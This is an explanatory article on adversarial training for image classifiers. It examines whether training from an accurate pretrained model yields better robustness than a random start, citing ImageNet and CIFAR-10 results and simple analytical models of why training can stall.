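# Why adversarial training works better when it starts from an accurate model

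## Adversarial training and the models it can start from

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify inputs correctly even when someone has deliberately altered them by a small amount, in whatever way does the most damage. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. At each training step, an attack changes the training images to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the changed images instead of the originals. Training has to start from some set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. These can be random, or they can come from a network already trained in the ordinary way. The choice affects how accurate and robust the finished network is, and under a strong attack a network that starts from random weights may fail to learn at all.

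### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet classified the changed picture as a gibbon. The picture and its labels also appear in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

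Such a small change can do this because all the shifts push in the same direction. Suppose one unit of the network computes a weighted sum of *n* input values, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker who adds ε to every value with a positive weight, and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one, raises the sum by ε·*m*·*n*. Each value moves by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with *n*, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether noise could replace adversarial examples in training. Networks trained on noisy images of handwritten digits still misclassified at least 86% of the adversarial test images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

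The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack must also clip its result to the range that an image can hold, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, so a value of 3 can only end between 0 and 11. The attacker may change all the values at once, each by its own amount. The size of the overall change is the largest change to any single value, a measure called the ℓ∞ norm.

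The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Far larger budgets don't make sense, because an attacker who can shift every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into the same flat grey, from which no classifier could recover the label.

### The objective and one step of training

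Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, which later work has largely kept:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and δ the attacker's change to the image. The loss *L* measures the network's error and is usually the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The inner maximisation finds the change within the budget that makes the loss highest. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the image distribution 𝒟, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to make the average small.

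Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation. Here the method climbs the loss.) PGD repeats one update several times:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

*Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020) used settings that are common on CIFAR-10: a budget of 8/255, a step size α of 2/255 and ten steps. With this budget, an image value of 120 can move between 112 and 128. Mądry and colleagues start the attack at a random point inside the budget, so the value might begin at 125. With the weights held fixed, a backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to that value. If the slope is positive, increasing the value raises the loss, so the attack adds 2, however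 steep the slope is, and the value becomes 127. If the slope is still positive at the next step, the value would go to 129, and the projection Π brings it back to 128. The attack updates every other value in the image at the same time by the same rule. Because it recomputes the slopes after each step, a value can also change direction later.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes less computation than PGD because it uses the whole perturbation budget in one step. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. This is why adversarial training uses several steps despite the extra computation.

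Once the attack has finished, the rest of the step is ordinary training. The network classifies the attacked image, and the loss compares its output with the original label, because a slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda. The gradient is then computed with respect to the weights, and the optimiser moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update does not use the unaltered image.

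Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so an update that lowers the loss on the current worst-case input might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient taken at a true maximiser of the inner problem gives a direction of descent for the whole problem. Real networks don't meet either condition, because they contain components with kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues could therefore use the theorem only as motivation, but the adversarial loss fell steadily during training in their experiments.

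Adversarial training is slow because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. Gupta and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 took 1.1 hours with ordinary training and 6.8 hours with adversarial training, on the same hardware and for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data). The attack also uses the network's current weights, so, unlike in ordinary training, the images the network trains on depend on those weights from the first batch.

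### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]$$

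Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at ε = 0, and researchers measure it by counting the images the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at larger ε is harder to measure because nobody can try every allowed change to an image. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low, and a weak attack can make a network seem more robust than it is.

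Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD is sometimes weak in this way. One cause is the fixed step size, which the experimenter has to guess. Another is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. This happened with a CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy was 81.30%. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy left the measured robust accuracy at 79.67%, while a broader set of attacks brought it down to 40.22%. Dividing all the network's output scores by a constant made PGD far more effective, even though it changes none of the network's decisions.

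Croce and Hein proposed two remedies, and most measurements in later work use one or the other. Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, so the experimenter chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found.

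AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the output scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

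Studies of starting points do not all measure robust accuracy with the same test. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) mostly reports accuracy under AutoAttack, while *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) mostly reports accuracy under ten steps of APGD on the cross-entropy. The second test is lighter, since AutoAttack runs each of its gradient attacks for 100 steps. For adversarially trained networks, the difference in measured accuracy is usually modest. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.75% under 100 steps of APGD on the cross-entropy and 44.04% under AutoAttack; on another network in the same comparison, the gap was 3.6 points. Comparisons within a study are therefore fairly reliable, but a gap of two or three points between studies could come from the tests alone.

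Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the proof takes one line. The change δ = 0 always lies within the budget, so any image that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change is also one that it classifies correctly unaltered, and hence

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}(f)\le\mathrm{Acc}_{0}(f).$$

The inequality compares two accuracies of the same network at the same moment, so it does not imply that adversarial training must start from an accurate network. Training can raise clean accuracy, and with it the limit on robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%, Singh and colleagues took randomly initialised networks to clean accuracies above 60% by adversarial training alone. High clean accuracy also does not guarantee any robust accuracy. One of the networks that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 93.52% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Ordinary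 training typically leaves a network in nearly that condition, with almost no robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gupta and colleagues. An accurate start therefore brings hardly any robustness with it, and if it helps, the benefit must come from how training proceeds from there.

Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training but only 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. This loss of clean accuracy in exchange for robustness is called the accuracy-robustness trade-off, and its size depends partly on the model that training starts from.

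### Four starting points

Experiments on this question start from four kinds of network, which differ in their earlier training and in whether they can already do the task.

| Starting point | Earlier training | Output layer | Clean accuracy on the task at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | None | Untrained | Chance level |
| Clean start | Without attacks, on the same task | Trained | High |
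| Non-robust backbone | Without attacks, on other data | New and untrained | Chance level |
| Robust backbone | With adversarial training, on other data | New and untrained | Chance level |

Adversarial training can start from an accurate model without using extra data. Singh and colleagues took publicly available networks already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and trained them adversarially on the same images. In some experiments, they replaced a network's first layers with new, mostly untrained ones. They then trained the whole network for another 100 epochs without attacks, so that it would be accurate when adversarial training began.

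A network's backbone is everything except its output layer. The backbone turns an image into a list of features, and the output layer turns those features into a score for each class. A backbone trained on one large collection of images can serve many other tasks, but each new task has its own classes and so needs a new output layer, which starts with random weights. Training then adjusts the backbone and the output layer together. When this second stage is adversarial, researchers call it robust fine-tuning. Earlier methods for it mostly assumed a robust backbone, but Ngnawé and colleagues note that nearly all the widely used pretrained models in public repositories are non-robust, since adversarial pretraining takes a lot of computation and few people do it.

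A non-robust backbone is pretrained but not yet accurate on the new task, whereas a clean start is already accurate. The two are easy to confuse because both come out of ordinary training and papers describe both as pretrained. For example, one of the tasks that Ngnawé and colleagues used is telling 100 variants of aircraft apart. A network trained on ImageNet and fitted with a new output layer for this task may well have features that contain much of what the task requires. But the output layer still combines those features at random, so the network's initial accuracy is about 1%, or about 0.4% on their task with 257 classes. It would become a clean start only after some ordinary fine-tuning on the aircraft images. Robust fine-tuning in its standard form skips that stage and applies the full attack from the first batch.

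## Random and clean starts compared on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues ran the most direct test of the starting point. They trained each architecture on ImageNet twice, once from random weights and once from a standard model that already classified ImageNet well. Both times, adversarial training lasted 50 epochs at a budget of 4/255, with two APGD steps per attack. The only augmentation (random alteration of the training images) was random cropping. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images.

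Singh and colleagues chose three architectures of similar size, with 22 to 29 million weights each. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, a modernised ResNet. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S lies between the two: it cuts the image into the same patches but processes them with convolutions. They also trained a version of each with a convolutional stem, a few small convolution layers that replace the step of cutting the image into patches.

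| Network | Random start: clean / robust (%) | Clean start: clean / robust (%) | Gain in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 4.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 / 31.7 | 68.0 / 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 62.1 / 33.5 | 69.5 / 41.8 | 8.3 |
| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 7.3 |
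| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 9.9 |

The clean start gave higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy in all six pairs. With 5,000 test images, the sampling error of an accuracy near 40% is about 0.7 points, and even the smallest gain is well above that. Singh and colleagues report one figure per setting, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown, but six gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

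During adversarial training, the clean accuracy of a randomly initialized network rises from 0.1%. The three standard models with convolutional stems started at 79.2% to 80.9% and lost roughly 8 to 12 points, but they still finished with higher clean accuracy than the randomly initialized networks. Their robust accuracy was also higher, so the better start did not simply trade one for the other.

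The clean start also made most of the networks more robust to attacks they had not trained against. Singh and colleagues tested two such attacks, which limit the total size of the change to the image (measured by the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 28.9% with the random start and 42.4% with the clean start. The exception was the plain ViT-S, which lost 1.0 point under the ℓ2 attack and 2.5 points under the ℓ1 attack.

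### Why an accurate start might help

Singh and colleagues proposed the clean start because adversarial training on ImageNet sometimes fails completely. They argue that a standard model's low loss on unaltered images helps considerably in the first stages of adversarial training. A standard model can already recognise the classes and needs to learn to do so under attack, whereas an untrained network has to learn what the classes look like from images that the attack keeps altering to mislead it.

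This explanation is plausible, but final accuracies can't confirm it, since the earlier training might help just as much later on. Better evidence comes from how well networks fit their training images. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a larger vision transformer, ViT-B, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 40 epochs. From random weights, it correctly classified only about 30% of the attacked training images. A network with such low training accuracy has an optimisation problem; overfitting would have produced high accuracy on the training images and low accuracy on the test images. Pretraining the transformer on ImageNet without attacks helped it fit the training images better and improved its robustness by about 20 points. Under AutoAttack, the gain was about 16 points on average.

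On CIFAR-10, however, such a network is a non-robust backbone, not a clean start, and it has already been trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs that the random start never had. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the starting point with the effect of extra data. Mo and colleagues found a similar pattern on Imagenette, a set of ten classes taken from ImageNet. This result is closer to the question because pretraining on ImageNet had already covered those ten classes, so the backbone could tell them apart and lacked only an output layer fitted to them. They used an older version of Imagenette to keep test images out of the pretraining, because the newer one reshuffles ImageNet's training and validation images.

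The first updates of adversarial training can ruin a run even from a pretrained start, at least in a ViT. Mo and colleagues normally used gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each update. Without clipping, the gradient of the pretrained ViT-B exploded at the beginning of adversarial training, and the network finished at 10% clean and robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which is the rate for guessing among ten classes. With clipping, it reached a robust accuracy of 48.33% on CIFAR-10 and 64.20% on Imagenette. The pretrained Swin-B, another transformer, trained successfully without clipping and lost about a point or less.

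The benefit of a clean start seems to level off once the starting model is about as good as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Both groups used ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in 21,000 classes, to test whether a better standard model helps more. Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from networks pretrained on this collection and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. Compared with the usual clean start, robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs, −0.3 after 300 epochs, and −0.4 for ViT-B after 50. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave slightly less robustness than pretraining on ImageNet.

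### Heavy augmentation

The clean start also let Singh and colleagues use the heavy augmentation that standard ImageNet training relies on. RandAugment applies random distortions to an image, MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle. These methods all make the images harder to learn from, and the attack adds to that difficulty.

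Earlier attempts to combine heavy augmentation with adversarial training had gone badly. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, got better results from weak augmentation, and their ConvNeXt training diverged unless they left out the heavy methods. Singh and colleagues' training also failed when they used heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights. With a clean start, they could use it from the first epoch, and it raised robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% for ConvNeXt-T and from 42.2% to 47.5% for the version with a convolutional stem.

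ConvNeXt-T thus gained 9.4 points over its original random start, and slightly more than half of that came with the augmentation. The other architectures needed longer training to benefit. Their robust accuracy changed by only −0.4 to +0.3 points within 50 epochs, but when Singh and colleagues extended the runs to 300 epochs, ViT-S gained another 4.8 points and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S another 5.7, compared with 2.1 for ConvNeXt-T.

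Heavy augmentation can also work from a random start. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a ViT-B from random weights with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs and reached a clean accuracy of 76.88% and a robust accuracy of 54.15%, at the time the highest on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues point out that such a long schedule lets the learning rate rise more gently at the beginning, and that ViT-B is a much larger network. The failed ConvNeXt run therefore shows that heavy augmentation can make training from a random start fail, but a slower beginning or a different architecture might have prevented the failure.

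### How much of the gain comes from extra training?

Both networks in the 50-epoch comparison get the same amount of adversarial training, but the one with the clean start has already had a full course of ordinary training on the same images. Singh and colleagues estimate the compute used in training by counting forward-and-backward passes per image. An epoch of ordinary training takes one pass and an epoch with a two-step attack takes three, so 50 epochs with the attack take 150.

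Ordinary training of a modern network can easily take longer than that. Mo and colleagues give 300 epochs as the usual figure for a Swin transformer on ImageNet. If the standard models here took about as long, each clean-start network had trained on each image about 450 times by the end, three times as often as its random-start counterpart. The networks with convolutional stems had trained on each image another 100 times during their extra epochs without attacks.

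Augmentation also differed. The standard models had trained on heavily augmented images, whereas the random-start networks trained only on random crops. The measured gain therefore combines the effects of an accurate start, more total training, and more varied training images.

A longer random-start run would help to separate them, but Singh and colleagues never trained a random start beyond 50 epochs. All their runs of 250 or 300 epochs began from standard models. The best substitute available is a comparison with longer runs by other groups, which they also list. The networks of Debenedetti and colleagues apparently began from random weights, since Singh and colleagues describe the same group's models for 8/255 as trained from scratch. The table below counts only the passes spent on adversarial training.

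| Network | Trained by | Start | Augmentation | Adversarial passes per image | Clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | Random | Crops only | 150 | 64.0 / 37.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti and colleagues | Apparently random | Weak | 220 | 71.6 / 44.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | Clean | Crops only | 150 | 69.4 / 41.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | Clean | Weak | 150 | 70.2 / 45.3 |
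| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | Random | Crops only | 150 | 61.5 / 31.8 |
| ViT-S | Debenedetti and colleagues | Apparently random | Weak | 220 | 66.8 / 37.9 |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | Clean | Crops only | 150 | 66.8 / 39.1 |
| ViT-B | Rebuffi and colleagues | Random | Heavy | 900 | 76.6 / 53.5 |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | Clean | Heavy | 150 | 73.3 / 50.0 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | Clean | Heavy | 750 | 76.3 / 54.7 |

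The ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues had a robust accuracy 7.3 points higher than the random-start ConvNeXt-T of Singh and colleagues, which is more than the 4.5 points that the clean start added. The fairest comparison is with the clean-start network that Singh and colleagues trained with the same weak augmentation (crops, horizontal flips and small colour shifts). That network had a robust accuracy only 0.9 points higher than the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues, and a clean accuracy 1.4 points lower. Its convolutional stem could account for most of the difference in robust accuracy, because the stem added 0.6 to 1.0 points in Singh and colleagues' other clean-start runs of this length.

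The results for ViT-S were similar. The original random start trailed the clean start by 7.3 points in robust accuracy, but the longer run by Debenedetti and colleagues came within 1.2 points and had equal clean accuracy.

For ViT-B, the long random-start run by Rebuffi and colleagues beat the 50-epoch clean start by 3.5 points, but it used far more computation, with 900 passes compared to 150 plus the ordinary training. The 250-epoch clean start was closer to the random start in computation and beat it by 1.2 points. But it also had a convolutional stem, which had added 2.6 points to the 50-epoch ViT-B, so starting with an accurate model shows no clear advantage at this length.

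The runs in each pair differ in more than their starting point. Debenedetti and colleagues used one attack step instead of two, and they raised the perturbation budget gradually at the beginning, which also makes the first stages easier for an untrained network. Still, the longer random-start runs all come much closer to the clean-start results than the 50-epoch runs did. A good part of the 4.5 to 9.9 point gap in the original comparison probably arose because the random-start runs were too short or poorly tuned.

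A clean start is still attractive in practice because anyone can download a standard ImageNet model instead of training one. Singh and colleagues started a ConvNeXt-T from a clean model and trained it with heavy augmentation. It reached 46.5% robust accuracy in 150 adversarial passes, 2.1 points more than Debenedetti and colleagues got in 220.

### How the leading robust models start

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. The leaderboard's ImageNet track at 4/255 held 30 models, none newer than 2024. The top entry was a large Swin transformer (Swin-L) combined with MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's features. It had a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%. MeanSparse is applied after training, so the starting point matters only for the underlying Swin-L.

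Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), who trained the leading Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L networks, report in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* that adversarial training is faster and works better when it starts from a model pretrained on a larger dataset than from a random initialisation. They tested pretraining alongside augmentation, weight averaging and other techniques, and used the results to choose their final settings. Their best networks therefore probably started from pretrained weights, but this general finding does not establish what each one started from. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses both the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L networks and describes their training as 300 epochs with stronger augmentation than its ResNet received.

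The leaderboard's labels don't show whether a model had a random or a clean start either. Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 ImageNet models as using no additional training data, but that could include clean starts, because a clean start on ImageNet needs no additional data. That leading groups start from accurate models is also only weak evidence that such a start is necessary. A group that can download a good standard model has good reason to use it even if it only saves time, and speed is the advantage that Liu and colleagues mention.

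### What a compute-matched test would need

A fair test would give both starts the same total number of passes, including the ordinary training that produced the standard model. Each epoch against a two-step attack takes three passes per image, so 300 epochs of ordinary training followed by 50 adversarial epochs would total 450 passes per image. The random start should therefore get 150 epochs against the same attack. Both networks should have the same architecture and augmentation throughout. If heavy augmentation makes the random start fail, researchers should report that and also compare the two starts under weaker augmentation.

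The training settings need separate tuning for each start, because settings that suit one can work badly for the other. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Debenedetti and colleagues use a large weight decay, but when Singh and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.5 in a clean-start ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 27.5%. Strong decay may erase what the standard model has learned before adversarial training can use it. A test that used the same weight decay for both starts could favour either one.

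The comparison should also cover several training lengths, such as 150 and 900 passes, to show whether a clean start produces a better network or only reaches the same result sooner. Repeated runs would show how often each start fails, which an average over successful runs leaves out.

Even with matched computation, the comparison would not show that accuracy is why the clean start works, because a trained network differs from a random one in many other ways. Testing this would require starting models that were trained for equally long but differ in clean accuracy, for instance by training some of them on partly wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues came closer to a matched design on the much smaller CIFAR-10, where they switched from ordinary to adversarial training partway through a run.

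## Why a strong attack can trap an untrained network

A network with random weights gives nearly the same output for every image, and adversarial training has to move it away from that state. Under a strong attack, this can take a very long time or never happen. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* by studying how the worst-case loss changes with the weights. (This is a different Liu from the one whose group trained the leading Swin-L.) A large perturbation budget can rule out every useful classifier, in which case no starting point helps. It can also make a useful classifier hard to reach from random weights, and only then can a better start help.

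### Budgets that leave no useful classifier

The simplest example of Liu and colleagues has one input, *x* = 1, and one weight, θ. The loss is log(1 + exp(θ*x*)), so training should make θ strongly negative. An attacker with budget ε can move the input anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The smallest value does the most damage when θ is negative, and the largest when θ is positive. Both cases fit into one formula for the worst-case loss:

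$$g_\varepsilon(\theta)=\log\big(1+\exp(\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|)\big)$$

At ε = 0.6, the attacker can lower the input from 1 to 0.4, which is still positive. A weight of −2 then gives a loss of 0.37, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0, and more negative weights lower the loss further. At ε = 1.2, the attacker can push the input to −0.2, reversing its sign. A weight of −2 now gives a loss of 0.91, and every weight other than zero gives a loss above 0.69. The best weight is therefore θ = 0, which makes the classifier give the same output for every input.

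Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues extends this to linear classifiers with *K* ≥ 3 classes. Such a classifier computes one weighted sum of the input values per class, and the matrix *W* holds all the weights. If *W* = 0, every class gets the same score, and the loss is log *K* whatever the attacker does. The theorem concerns the set

$$\mathcal{T}_\varepsilon=\big\{W:\ 0\in\arg\min_{\gamma}\,g_\varepsilon(x,\gamma W)\big\},$$

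which contains every *W* that cannot beat the constant classifier however one rescales it. The set can only grow as the budget grows: if ε₁ ≥ ε₂, then 𝒯 at ε₂ lies inside 𝒯 at ε₁. Above some threshold it contains every possible *W*, so *W* = 0 minimises the worst-case loss and, in the words of Liu and colleagues, "training completely fails".

The set grows with the budget because a larger budget gives the attacker more options. The loss of any nonzero *W* therefore cannot fall, while the loss at zero stays at log *K*, so a classifier that could not beat the constant one under a smaller budget cannot beat it under a larger one.

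The largest absolute input value is a threshold that works for all classifiers. If ε is at least this large, the attacker can set the whole input to zero. Every class then scores zero, so the worst-case loss is at least log *K* for every *W*. In the one-weight example, this threshold is 1. The formula in the published proof does not give a single threshold, because it depends on *W* and grows without limit as *W* approaches zero.

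The exact threshold is known for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that setting all weights to zero is optimal exactly when

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^{\top}y\|}{\|y\|_1}.$$

The rows of *X* are the training inputs, *y* lists their targets, and the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the attack. With a single training example, the threshold equals the size of the input, so the attacker has to be able to erase it. With several examples, the threshold can be smaller than the largest input. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 0.2 and both have the target 1, the threshold is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. An attacker with this budget can't erase the input of 1, but it can flip the sign of the input of 0.2, so any small gain from using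 the first input comes with an equal loss on the second.

These linear examples don't show that the starting point matters, because their worst-case losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. At ε = 0.6, training the one-weight model from θ = 0 produces a useful classifier. At ε = 1.2, training returns the weight to zero even if ordinary training has already made it strongly negative.

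*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a result on linear classifiers. The paper proves that when a linear classifier can separate two classes even under attack, gradient descent with any constant learning rate turns the weights towards the same direction from any fixed start. This direction keeps the attacked examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Convergence is very slow, with an error that shrinks like ln ln *t* / ln *t* after *t* updates.

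### A plateau near zero

The starting point matters once a model has two layers. The model *f*(*x*) = *abx*, with one weight per layer, illustrates this, though it is not from Liu and colleagues' experiments. Its only training input is *x* = 1, with the label +1, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−*f*)). While both weights are positive, the attacker does best by lowering the input to 1 − ε, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−(1 − ε)*ab*)).

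If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal. When gradient descent takes small steps, each weight grows as

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,b}{1+\exp\big((1-\varepsilon)ab\big)}\ \approx\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\,a\quad\text{near zero,}$$

where time *t* is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The gradient for *a* contains the factor *b*, and the gradient for *b* contains the factor *a*. When both are small, both gradients are small, so the region around zero is a plateau. The attack makes it flatter still through the factor 1 − ε.

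| Budget ε | Time for both weights to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 | Time from 0.01 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 108 |

The one-weight model has no such plateau. Its slope near zero is also proportional to 1 − ε but doesn't depend on the size of the weight. At ε = 0.9, the weight takes about 1.8 time units to move from 0.01 to 0.1 away from zero in the useful direction, compared with 46 for the two-layer model.

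A model that starts with ordinary training is already past the plateau when the attack begins. Ordinary training brings both weights to 2 in about 19 time units. If the attack then begins at ε = 0.9, the weights grow about 160 times as fast as they would from 0.01 under the same attack. The model also withstands the attack immediately, because its score on the attacked input is still positive, at 0.4. Training against the attack from the beginning takes 108 units to reach the same weights, so starting with ordinary training is faster even when its 19 units are included.

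For any budget below 1, the plateau only delays learning. But real training runs have a fixed length, and a run that ends before the weights leave the plateau looks like a complete failure. Above 1, the attacker can reverse the sign of the input, and the worst-case loss pushes the weights towards zero wherever they begin, so a better start doesn't help, just as in the linear models.

The example favours a clean start more than real images do. It has only one feature, so ordinary training has to learn the feature that robust classification needs. On images, ordinary training may also learn features that the attacker can easily reverse.

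### The first updates in deep networks

Common initialisation schemes set the weights of a deep network close to zero, so the network may start on a similar plateau. Liu and colleagues measured the loss of randomly drawn networks on CIFAR-10 and found an average of 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 under an attack with a budget of 8/255. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3026. The random networks were therefore almost constant classifiers, and the attack could barely increase their loss.

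They then trained ResNet18 networks, half as wide as usual, and tracked the first 2,000 updates under several attack budgets. With a large budget, the gradients were small and the weights stayed near their initial values. With a small budget, the gradients were larger, the weights moved further, and the error on attacked training images fell faster. The first 500 updates on MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, followed the same pattern.

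This matches the two-layer example's prediction, but the measurements show only that training starts slowly, not that the network stays trapped. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the same kind of ResNet18 finished training from random weights with 81.4% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy under 100 steps of APGD, so a randomly initialized network can leave the plateau within an ordinary training run. The delay can matter more when the task is harder or the run is shorter, and a similar delay can occur in robust fine-tuning on a new task.

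### Dead layers in narrow networks

Some networks get stuck permanently. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit receives a negative value for every training image, it always outputs zero, and researchers call it dead. Adversarial training favours dead units because an attacker can't change their output by changing the image.

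One dead unit does little harm, but if a whole layer dies, the layers after it receive the same values for every image, and the network becomes a constant classifier. The layers before it receive no gradient, so they can't learn anything that would revive it. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens when the network is narrow and the budget is large. A narrow layer has fewer units, so fewer have to die before the whole layer is dead.

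In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) report a result that fits this account. They trained a very narrow network on MNIST, with two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second. It reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training, but adversarial training from random weights left both its clean and robust accuracy at 11.35%. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are ones, so the network was almost certainly classifying every image as a one.

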